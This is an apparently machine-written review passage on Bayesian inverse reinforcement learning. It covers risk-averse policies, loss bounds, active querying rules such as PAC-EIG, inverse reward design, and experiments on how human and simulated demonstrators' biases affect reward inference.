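In the grid with one unknown tile from the QVIRL paper by Bajgar and colleagues, the mean policy crosses the tile because it values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the cautious learner goes round. With the prior's standard deviation of 10 and the discount factor of 0.8, the subtraction would have been at least 16 instead of 5.3, so the single demonstration had already removed most of the uncertainty about the tile.

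The choice also depends on how cautious the designer wants the learner to be. Subtracting one standard deviation would lower the value of crossing to about 5.35, and the learner would still cross. Which choice is right depends on the tile's true reward, so finding out which rule does better requires testing many grids.

### Random grids with few demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues tested the learner's policy on the 100 random 8×8 grids they had used to check calibration, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. The policy started from a state chosen at random from all 64, so at least 61% of the starts were in states that no demonstration visited. In one step out of ten, a random action replaced the action the policy chose.

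For ValueWalk (which samples from the exact posterior), QVIRL and AVRIL, they tested a mean policy and a cautious policy that maximises the CVaR for the worst 10% of cases under the method's own posterior. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy for the true reward. The last two columns evaluate each policy under ValueWalk's posterior instead of the true reward:

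| Policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, mean | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| QVIRL, mean | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 37 | 27 | 14 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64 | −4 |

With exact sampling, the learner achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random behaviour, and QVIRL came close. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than acting at random.

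Every state in these grids has its own reward, with an independent prior, so the learner couldn't recognise an unvisited state as similar to a visited one. Everything it learned about unvisited states came from planning, as with the patch of mud that the walker avoided. It also didn't need to know much about them, because a learner that starts in an unfamiliar corner can do well by taking a short path to a state that the demonstrations showed to be good. The comparison did not include a cloned policy, so it doesn't show how much of the score depends on inferring rewards.

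For ValueWalk, whose posterior was exact, caution left the true return unchanged, lowered the average over the posterior by 4 points, and improved the worst cases by 2, which is within the margin of error. For QVIRL, caution lowered the average over the posterior by 17 points and improved the worst cases by less than 1. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. They also write that caution lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's return rose from −22 to 37. AVRIL had the least accurate posterior and gained the most from caution.

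The best policy for the true reward scores poorly under the posterior because it doesn't avoid states that the learner is uncertain about. ValueWalk's mean policy shows the opposite gap, since it should earn 112 according to the posterior but really earned 75. This gap has at least two possible causes. One is that the scale is based on each grid's true reward, so the same estimate converts to a higher score in a grid with poor rewards. The other is a small error in the prior. When Bajgar and colleagues generated the grids, they made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, so the episode ends there. The prior didn't include this rule, so the learner was too optimistic about the states where it could stay.

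### Bounds on the loss

Brown and Niekum tested the upper bound on loss that their learner computes from sampled rewards. When 1,000 samples are sorted from lowest to highest loss, the 950th loss estimates the 95th percentile. To be 95% confident of not underestimating that percentile, the learner uses the 961st loss instead. This margin is correct only if the samples are independent. Samples from an MCMC algorithm tend to resemble the ones before them, so the margin should be larger.

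The test used 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert, and the learner's policy came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The average bound on the policy's loss was 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound, which doesn't use a posterior, was 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine, although no policy can lose more than 10 in these grids. By their formula, the learner would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.94.

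Although these figures don't show it, the older bound has the advantage of needing neither a prior over rewards nor a Boltzmann model. Brown and Niekum tested what happens when the Boltzmann model is wrong by making the expert choose a random action 20% of the time, regardless of how much reward this might lose. The bounds were still highly accurate when the assumed β was above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, the learner treated the expert's random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true loss.

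They also used the bound to rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bound from the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

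The worst-case bound compares how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature, then assumes that the reward penalises the largest difference. Here it ranks the safe policy last, because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The bound from the posterior ranks all three policies correctly, because the demonstrator repeatedly changed lanes to avoid collisions, which would be unlikely if lanes mattered more than collisions.

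### Policies that limit the risk

A bound can show that a policy is risky, but it doesn't supply a better one. Brown and Niekum improved a policy by changing its action in one state at a time, always choosing the change that lowered the bound most. On a small grid with one demonstration and a second, undemonstrated starting point, the resulting policy avoided red cells, whereas the policy for the most probable reward did less to avoid them.

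Brown, Niekum and Petrik replaced this trial and error with the linear program described earlier, which finds the best trade-off between the mean and the CVaR. Their first test used only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each the learner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but there is a small chance that it is very expensive, and the possible cost grows as the machine ages. The mean policy never replaced parts. A policy that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate policies gave up a little average reward and did much better in the worst cases.

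Their second test used the grid of red and white cells in which the demonstration doesn't reach the top right corner. They drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and compared the resulting policies with those from maximum-entropy IRL and an earlier worst-case method. Both older methods are designed to match how often the demonstrator encountered each feature, which made their policies partly random. Maximum-entropy IRL sometimes moved away from the exit, and the worst-case method did not always finish quickly. The policies based on the posterior had better average and worst-case results.

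However, Brown, Niekum and Petrik measured those results on the same 2,000 rewards that they had used to compute their policies, so by construction no other policy could have achieved a better combination of mean and CVaR on them. The comparison shows what older methods lose by ignoring the posterior, but not how any of the policies would perform under a demonstrator's real reward. They also warn that their method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty that the learner's posterior contains.

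The linear program needs known dynamics and a list of all states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes both requirements. The learner tries out its current policy, adds up the reward of each attempt under every sampled reward function, and finds the reward functions under which the policy does worst. It then adjusts the policy to increase a weighted sum of the average return and the return under those worst reward functions. Because it reuses each attempt for all the reward functions, the method needs more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning but no more experience. When limited demonstrations left the reward highly ambiguous, the method performed significantly better than leading imitation methods.

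In that test the learner inferred its posterior from preferences between demonstrations, using the technique from Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX outscored the best demonstration in its Atari games, so its policies must have played in ways that no demonstration showed. But its demonstrations were ranked, and a ranking indicates which changes in behaviour are improvements, so a learner can extrapolate beyond the best demonstration. The Boltzmann model lacks this information and assumes that every demonstration is close to optimal.

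### When the evidence is a written reward function

In *Inverse Reward Design*, the paper with the lava example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's written reward function, instead of a demonstration, as evidence about what the designer wants. If w̃ are the weights the designer wrote and w are the true ones,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment).

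This resembles the Boltzmann model, except that the designer chooses between reward functions instead of actions. So the normalising sum runs over all the reward functions the designer could have written.

Suppose a designer tests a robot at the original fork, where the long route is worth 7.29 and the short one m + 9, and writes down m = −5. Assume that the robot plans optimally, that β = 1, and that the designer chooses among 0, −2 and −5, which are also the equally likely true values. Writing −2 or −5 makes the robot take the long route, while writing 0 makes it take the short one. The posterior probabilities of 0, −2 and −5 are then 13%, 37% and 50%. If the designer had written −2 instead, the posterior would be the same, because the robot would still have taken the long route. A robot that took −5 literally would be certain of that value, even though the test gave the designer no reason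 to choose correctly between −2 and −5.

Demonstrations contain no information about an unfamiliar terrain. A written reward function does assign the terrain a value, often by accident, and the learner has to work out that this value is meaningless. After that, learning from a written reward is much like learning from demonstrations. One of the approximations in the paper calculates how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats this behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and applies maximum-entropy IRL.

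Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach on grids where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. The robot planned for the worst reward in a sample from its posterior. They measured how often it entered lava, compared with a robot that took the written reward literally, in four versions of the problem:

- The robot could recognise lava, but the designer had given it no meaningful weight.
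- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other the target.
- The robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain, and the designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target.
- A classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the robot saw only its output.

The Bayesian robot entered lava less often than the robot that took the written reward literally. In the third version, the Bayesian robot had no indicator for lava, but many reward functions that penalised lava's unusual numbers fitted the written reward equally well. Because the robot planned for the worst case, it avoided lava. The fourth version was much harder for every method because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

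These results depend on the planner as well as on the inference. Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several forms of worst-case planning and chose the ones that did best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it over a whole path, partly because they had only a limited sample of rewards. Over a whole path, a single sampled reward has to give every terrain a low value, whereas at separate steps a different sample can do so for each terrain. The best reference point was the average of the features in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

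Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the method can't be expected to work if no reward in the prior comes close to the true one. For example, if a robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't represent what the designer wanted. The experiment used only simulated designers, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

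### Choosing what to ask the expert

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound on the loss to decide where the learner should ask the expert for help. For each possible starting state, the learner calculates a high percentile of its policy's loss, known as the value at risk. It asks the expert what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold for every starting state. The threshold can be a percentage of the best achievable value, such as 5%, which is easier to choose than a number in units of reward.

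On 8×8 grids with 48 features, the value-at-risk rule reduced the loss faster than random queries did, and faster than an older rule under which the learner asks about the states where it is most uncertain about the expert's action. One grid shows why the older rule was slower. From every cell on the right-hand side, the agent had to cross a blue cell. With the older rule, the learner asked about two states there, although the second answer couldn't improve the policy. With the value-at-risk rule, it asked about one of those states and then about a state beside a yellow cell that the agent could avoid.

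In another version, the robot shows the expert what it would do, and the expert marks the good and bad parts. The robot learned more from each question when it used an existing method that maximises information about the reward, but that method took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the value-at-risk rule. Random questions were not much worse than value-at-risk questions on these grids because almost every state was informative. On a grid with few informative states, Brown and colleagues found that random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero.

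In another simulation, a robot learned to set a table, where every new arrangement of objects is an unseen state. It had to learn either to put a spoon in a bowl or to put a vase in the middle of the table without placing it on other objects. The robot chose each question from 50 random arrangements, and the researchers then measured its errors on 200 others. Over 100 trials, choosing questions by the value-at-risk rule led to smaller errors than choosing them at random. The bound stayed above the worst actual error and became tighter with each demonstration.

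Choosing by value at risk can still lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row. At the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and at the second, one earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which at either point. With γ = 0.9, it could lose up to 22 if it starts at the first decision, mostly from a mistake at the second, and up to 20 if it starts at the second, so it asks about the first. If the learner is equally likely to start at either, a perfect answer about the first decision lowers the expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, while a perfect answer about the second would lower it to 1.

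PAC-EIG considers the loss from each choice, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. In every state, it compares the learner's current action with each alternative. The learner's action is labelled correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ), and wrong otherwise. The learner then queries the state where it expects to learn the most about these labels.

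Information about the total loss would not be enough. Suppose the learner's current action earns 0, and of two other actions, one earns 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. It already knows that it is losing 50 compared with the best action, so it can learn nothing more about the size of the loss. But it could still learn a great deal about which of the two is the better action.

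### The guarantee and the jail

The proof of PAC-EIG's guarantee, that the loss will eventually be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, has three steps. First, if no policy meets this standard yet, there must be a state where the learner's action is wrong with a probability of at least δ divided by the number of states. Second, the learner always uses the action most likely to be optimal, so in that state there is also a reasonable chance that its action is correct. A Boltzmann expert would behave differently in the two cases, so one observation should provide at least

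δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

units of information, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Third, the learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can't keep gaining this much forever.

In the earlier example this minimum is about five billionths of a unit, which is why the limit is 250 billion questions. The proof assumes a finite environment with known dynamics, a Boltzmann expert with a known β, and a learner that can request a demonstration from any state. The probability 1 − δ comes from the learner's posterior, so it holds for the true reward only to the extent that the prior and the expert model are right.

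Even a loose guarantee of this kind means the learner cannot get stuck. Under an earlier rule, proposed by Kweon and colleagues in 2023, the learner can get stuck repeating its first question. It asks for demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule on a grid with a goal worth 100, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All five actions in the jail have the same result, so a Boltzmann expert chooses among them uniformly at random, which makes its choice as unpredictable as possible. The learner asked about the jail every time and gained no useful information. With either PAC-EIG or a related rule that maximises information about the reward, the learner found an optimal policy within ten questions in all 16 versions of the grid.

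The old rule fails because it doesn't distinguish the expert's randomness from the learner's ignorance. The expert's choice in the jail has 2.32 bits of uncertainty, but all of it would remain if the learner knew the reward, so the information gain is zero. Suppose the learner thinks m is equally likely to be 0 or −5. The walker's choice at the original fork then has only 0.99 bits of uncertainty, but knowing m would reduce this to 0.42, so watching the walker choose once provides 0.57 bits of information about m.

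On grids with random rewards, the advantage over the value-at-risk rule depended on the starting states. In a 10×10 grid with only two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit reached zero loss within 50 questions. Plain PAC-EIG, the value-at-risk rule and the reward-information rule performed about equally, and all did worse, so the benefit came from the weighting. In an 8×8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule roughly matched both information rules, while the rule that got stuck in the jail stopped making significant progress after about 50 questions.

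Choosing good questions also requires an accurate posterior. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested the reward-information rule on random grids, with three ways of computing the posterior and up to 30 questions. QVIRL did nearly as well as exact sampling, but AVRIL stopped improving after ten questions. QVIRL also made it possible to choose questions in the Lunar Lander simulator, where both the reward-information and value-at-risk rules did much better than random questions. The learner chose from 100 states the expert had visited in other recordings, so this test didn't include states the expert would never reach.

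### Simulated experts who obey the model

In most of these experiments, the expert chose actions using the formula the learner assumed, often with the same β, and the rewards were drawn from roughly the learner's prior. Failure under these favourable conditions is strong evidence against a method. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than random behaviour even though the learner had the correct dynamics and β, and the unpredictability rule failed in the jail test even though the expert behaved exactly as assumed.

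Success in such a simulation is weaker evidence, because Ramachandran and Amir's theorem already implies that the mean policy has the highest average reward if the prior and the model of the expert are correct. A good score mainly confirms that the algorithm computes the posterior well enough. It also shows how well the policy performs with a given number of demonstrations, which the theorem doesn't. But it can't show that people choose as the model assumes or that a designer's prior fits their wishes.

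When the model is wrong, the learner's own measures of risk are wrong too. Suppose a walker doesn't mind mud (m = 0) but has never noticed the short route, and takes the long one six times. With equal priors on 0, −2 and −5, the learner becomes about 96% sure that m is −5. At the fork with seven dry tiles, it takes the dry route and calculates that the 95th percentile of its loss is zero, but the real loss is 4.22. A learner that uses the value-at-risk rule would then stop asking questions. Asking at the new fork wouldn't help if the walker overlooks the muddy route there too.

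## Experiments on human demonstrators

To test whether people choose as the Boltzmann model assumes, researchers need human demonstrators whose reward function they already know. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that such people are hard to find because researchers who ask people what they want, or infer it from their behaviour, must make assumptions about the biases they hope to measure.

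A few studies give real people a game or a paid task with a known goal. Others simulate human biases, or ask people to judge the behaviour of invented characters, which tests people as observers rather than demonstrators.

### People as observers

In psychology, inverse planning means inferring someone's goals by assuming that the person plans efficiently. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals as a Bayesian learner would. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots, described as aliens, move through a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

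In the second experiment, 16 people saw the path up to a late point and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind earlier. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three Boltzmann models, which differed in the goals an alien could have, and with a simple rule that considers only the last move. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings:

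| Model of the alien | Goal, judged during the path | Goal, judged in hindsight | Route from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The participants treated rejected routes as evidence, as the learner does in the mud example. When an alien walked around a wall that had a gap, participants thought the alien was less likely to be heading for the goal behind the gap, because it could have gone straight through. They didn't infer this when the wall was solid.

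The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because both gave the same goal for most paths. Their predictions differed when the latest move fitted two goals equally well. In those cases, people still favoured the goal that fitted the whole path, which the last-move rule cannot explain.

These results concern what people expect of others. Someone can expect an alien to take the shortest route and still fail to find the shortest route to work. The best-fitting values of β in the three experiments were 2, 0.5 and 5. They describe how consistent the participants expected the aliens to be, and do not measure the β of a person giving a demonstration. However, the study supports Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share assumptions about how others plan.

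*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended the approach to characters with false beliefs or inconsistent preferences. The characters discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the character takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same two payments are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the character plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

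One character, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In a third example, a character chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as random. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the character prefers the café overall, and this rises if the prior makes very random behaviour less likely.

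In the first experiment of that paper, 120 people rated possible explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. But they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, so they didn't have to infer the preference from these routes alone. Since Alice and Beth are invented, the experiment can show that the model agrees with people's judgments, but not that it recovers what a real person wants.

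### Performing and teaching

The Boltzmann model assumes that experts act for their own reward, but a person asked for a demonstration may try to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (NeurIPS 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether this changes behaviour. The version they posted in autumn 2026 adds the supplementary material but no new experiments or results.

Their model of a teacher gives a path j the probability

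P(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α,

where P_observer is the posterior of a Bayesian learner who thinks the teacher is simply doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. The walker who took the dry route to teach a child about mud misled the learner into inferring m = −5, although her own m was −2. A teacher who followed this formula would usually avoid that mistake. The learner gives −2 a probability of 41% if she crosses the mud and 12% if she takes the dry route. With α = 1, she would therefore cross 77% of the time.

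For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the data of 59. Each participant moved through a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. People in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching that goal. People in the "Show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner performed after seeing their moves, without having been told the goal.

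For two of the goals, one approach identified the goal more clearly than the other approaches did. In three trials per goal, the Show group used the clearer approach 1.82 times on average and the Do group 1.05 times. The Show group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, a difference the teaching model hadn't predicted.

The second experiment, with 58 people after exclusions, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe, with a reward of 0, or dangerous, with a reward of −2, and the participants knew which. The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group walked over more of the safe colours and often went back and forth between them, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 in the Do group. Both groups earned about the same reward, because detours over safe tiles did not reduce it.

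The Boltzmann model fitted the Do group better, and the teaching model fitted the Show group better. This remained true when Ho and colleagues allowed for very random behaviour in the Boltzmann model, so teaching is not just a noisier way of doing the task.

They then gave the recorded paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, which finds the feature weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is performing the task rather than teaching it, yet it recovered the true weights more accurately from the Show group. One reason may be that the researchers had restricted the weights of the coloured tiles to zero or below. Without this, the algorithm could have wrongly given a positive weight to a safe colour that demonstrators stepped on repeatedly. To avoid that error, a Bayesian learner would need a similar restriction in its prior or a model of teaching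 in its likelihood.

In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that such demonstrations depend on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. This understanding gives a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration its special meaning.

### Real players and a wrong model

People deliberately depart from the Boltzmann model when they teach, but they also make mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how such mistakes affect the inferred reward. Ten people played Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places, and the learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from their play. The players generally misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. A learner that assumes near-optimal play would tend to infer that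 the pad was where the lander came down.

Hong and colleagues trained a single cloned policy on the recordings of all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. The learner modeled the human as a mixture of this clone and a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred position fell as the clone's share of the mixture increased.

The error had to vanish at the end, because the learner then assumed only the clone, which was exactly the right model. More usefully, the researchers saw no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward. But a clone that averages ten people may not behave like any of them. The players may also not be typical, since the paper's acknowledgements thank members of the researchers' own laboratory for demonstrations.

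The paper also contains two theorems. The first is that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is some expert who behaves almost as the learner assumes in every state, but whose reward is far from the one the learner infers. Hong and colleagues think such an expert is unlikely in practice, because the proof constructs the expert by changing action probabilities at exactly the demonstrated actions.

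The second theorem is more optimistic. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the learner's estimate. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the parameters change, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy).

The KL divergence is the one AVRIL uses, averaged here over the states the expert visits. This condition on the curve rules out, for example, someone who starts to prefer vanilla when the reward for chocolate rises. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

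The bound can be loose even when it applies. For the walker with m = −2 and a discount factor of 0.8, the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If m must lie between −5 and 0, c is about 0.035 and the divergence is 0.16, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.0, while the actual error is 1.17. Hong and colleagues also give a formula that limits the divergence when only the discount factor is wrong, but here that limit is 200, while the actual divergence is 0.16. The theorem shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but a designer couldn't use it to calculate a useful margin of safety.

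Skalse and Abate object to measuring error as a distance between reward parameters. Two rewards can produce the same behaviour even though their parameters are far apart, as the view reward and the climb reward do. Rewards with almost equal parameters can also rank two routes in opposite order. Hong and colleagues set the first problem aside by assuming that the demonstrations identify a single reward, and they acknowledge that better measures exist. The objection matters less in their Lunar Lander test, where the parameter is a position and a small error means aiming slightly to one side of the pad.

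They also simulated demonstrators who underestimated randomness, cared too much about the near future or hadn't finished learning the task. Here too, a small divergence between the assumed and the true policy came with a small error in the inferred reward. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour much more in some environments than in others.

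### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators. They modified the equation for optimal values in eight ways, to represent biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and random error. Their first test used 20 random environments with ten states each, 64 candidate reward functions and exact Bayesian inference.

They first gave the learner the correct model of each bias. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight biases (all but loss aversion) had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator.

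An example on a small icy grid shows how a demonstrator's bias can help with inferring rewards. The grid has a large reward beyond a hole and a small reward nearby. A rational demonstrator goes round the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1, so the small reward's value can't be inferred from the demonstration. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0.

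Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four reward functions. The log loss comes from Bayesian inference, and the other two measures from a method that returns a single estimate:

| | Driver plans 7 steps ahead | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
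| Similarity of estimated and true reward | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Normalised return | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A learner that gave each of the four rewards a probability of 25% would get a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about their reward by watching them. Drivers with a shorter horizon went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A policy that cloned their behavior would do the same, but a learner that knows they have a short horizon can infer that they value speed and plan a better way to achieve it.

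A poor estimate of the reward doesn't always lead to poor driving. In the last row, the estimate from the drivers with the longest horizon had a similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward, but planning with it still gave a return of 0.86.

These results show that biases can help, but they don't show that real people's biases do, because Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with the best setting of each bias, and those settings weren't always realistic. For example, people often overestimate their control over random events, but the best setting for this bias was at the opposite extreme, where the demonstrator treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely.

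The learner also needs a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its inferences were worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. On the icy grid, a demonstrator who plans up to four steps ahead can take only the nearby reward into account. A Boltzmann learner infers that this reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

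The same happens with the walker who never notices the short route and takes the long one six times. The probability the learner assigns to the true value, m = 0, falls from one third to about one in 65,000.

A learner that knew the kind of bias the demonstrator had, but not its strength, often did much better than a Boltzmann learner. Even a learner that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness did better. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations, but they haven't tested this on anyone.

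### Learning the bias from data

If a designer doesn't know which bias to expect, the learner could try to infer it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the need with a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

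Shah and colleagues used a neural network, structured like a planning algorithm, that predicts a policy from a map and a reward function. They can train it to reproduce how a demonstrator plans, then hold it fixed and search for the reward that best explains a new policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward, so Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the reward functions for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained the network on optimal behaviour and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

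The demonstrators were again simulated. Six made no random errors: one was optimal and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time in one of two ways. Six more had the same ways of planning but also chose with Boltzmann noise. On random 14×14 grids, Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a learner would earn by planning optimally for the reward it had inferred:

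| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Bias learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Bias learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, no learned bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

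Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their evidence is that, with an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98%, while the two methods that learned the bias earned 87% and 89%.

The paper's results for the other demonstrators are more favourable to learning the bias. The exact planner was best when the demonstrator made no random errors, but it earned only 9% with the ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, both methods that learned the bias beat it. Since real people make random errors, the fair comparison would be with an exact planner that allows for the right amount of noise.

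The version without known rewards needed the starting assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal. Without it, the learner earned 3% of the maximum. The number of demonstrations is also an obstacle, because few people would provide complete policies for 8,000 tasks.

### Situations without demonstrations

Most of these experiments evaluate the inferred reward in the same environment as the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues give no guarantee about performance in other environments, because in some of them a small error in the reward would cause a large loss.

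Shah and colleagues did test their learners in new layouts, by moving the walls and keeping the rewards. They measured how often each learner predicted the demonstrator's action, which requires both the inferred reward and the assumed planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were almost the reverse of those for reward:

| Method | Reward earned in the original layouts | Actions predicted in new layouts |
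| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Bias learned from known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Bias learned, starting near optimal | 89% | 64% |
| Bias learned, no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

With five possible actions, random guessing would score 20%. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers every method's score. The last method learned a reward that was useless for planning, but it predicted behaviour in the new layouts best. A badly wrong reward didn't harm prediction as long as the learner kept the planner paired with it. Bayesian IRL normally optimises the inferred reward, but Shah and colleagues didn't measure how much reward a learner would earn by doing this in the new layouts.

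The third experiment by Baker and colleagues tested people's predictions in a new situation. When an alien repeatedly made a detour through the same square from different starting points, participants expected it to pass through that square from a new starting point too. They were less inclined to expect this if the detour was small or an obstacle could explain it. A Bayesian learner made nearly the same predictions when its prior allowed for stops along the way, but always predicted the direct route when its prior allowed only a single fixed goal.

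Few of the studies combine real demonstrators with a test in new situations:

| Study | Who acted | Role of real people | Test in new situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues | Animated aliens | 16, 16 and 23 observers | Predicted routes from a new start |
| Evans and colleagues, first experiment | Invented characters | 120 observers | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Real people | 59 and 58 demonstrators | None for the learning algorithm |
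| Hong and colleagues | A clone of real players, and simulations | 10 demonstrators | None |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulations | None | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulations | None | Predicted actions after walls moved |

Ho and colleagues came closest to a direct test of imitation in unseen states. They told the Show group that another person would apply what the group taught to a separate grid. The researchers knew the true reward of every tile, so they could have planned on that grid with the learned weights and measured how much reward an apprentice earns where no one has demonstrated. Instead, they compared the learned weights with the true ones, which can differ without reducing an apprentice's reward. For example, a wrong weight for cyan tiles makes no difference on a grid where the best route never comes near one.

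## Evidence from recorded behaviour and language models

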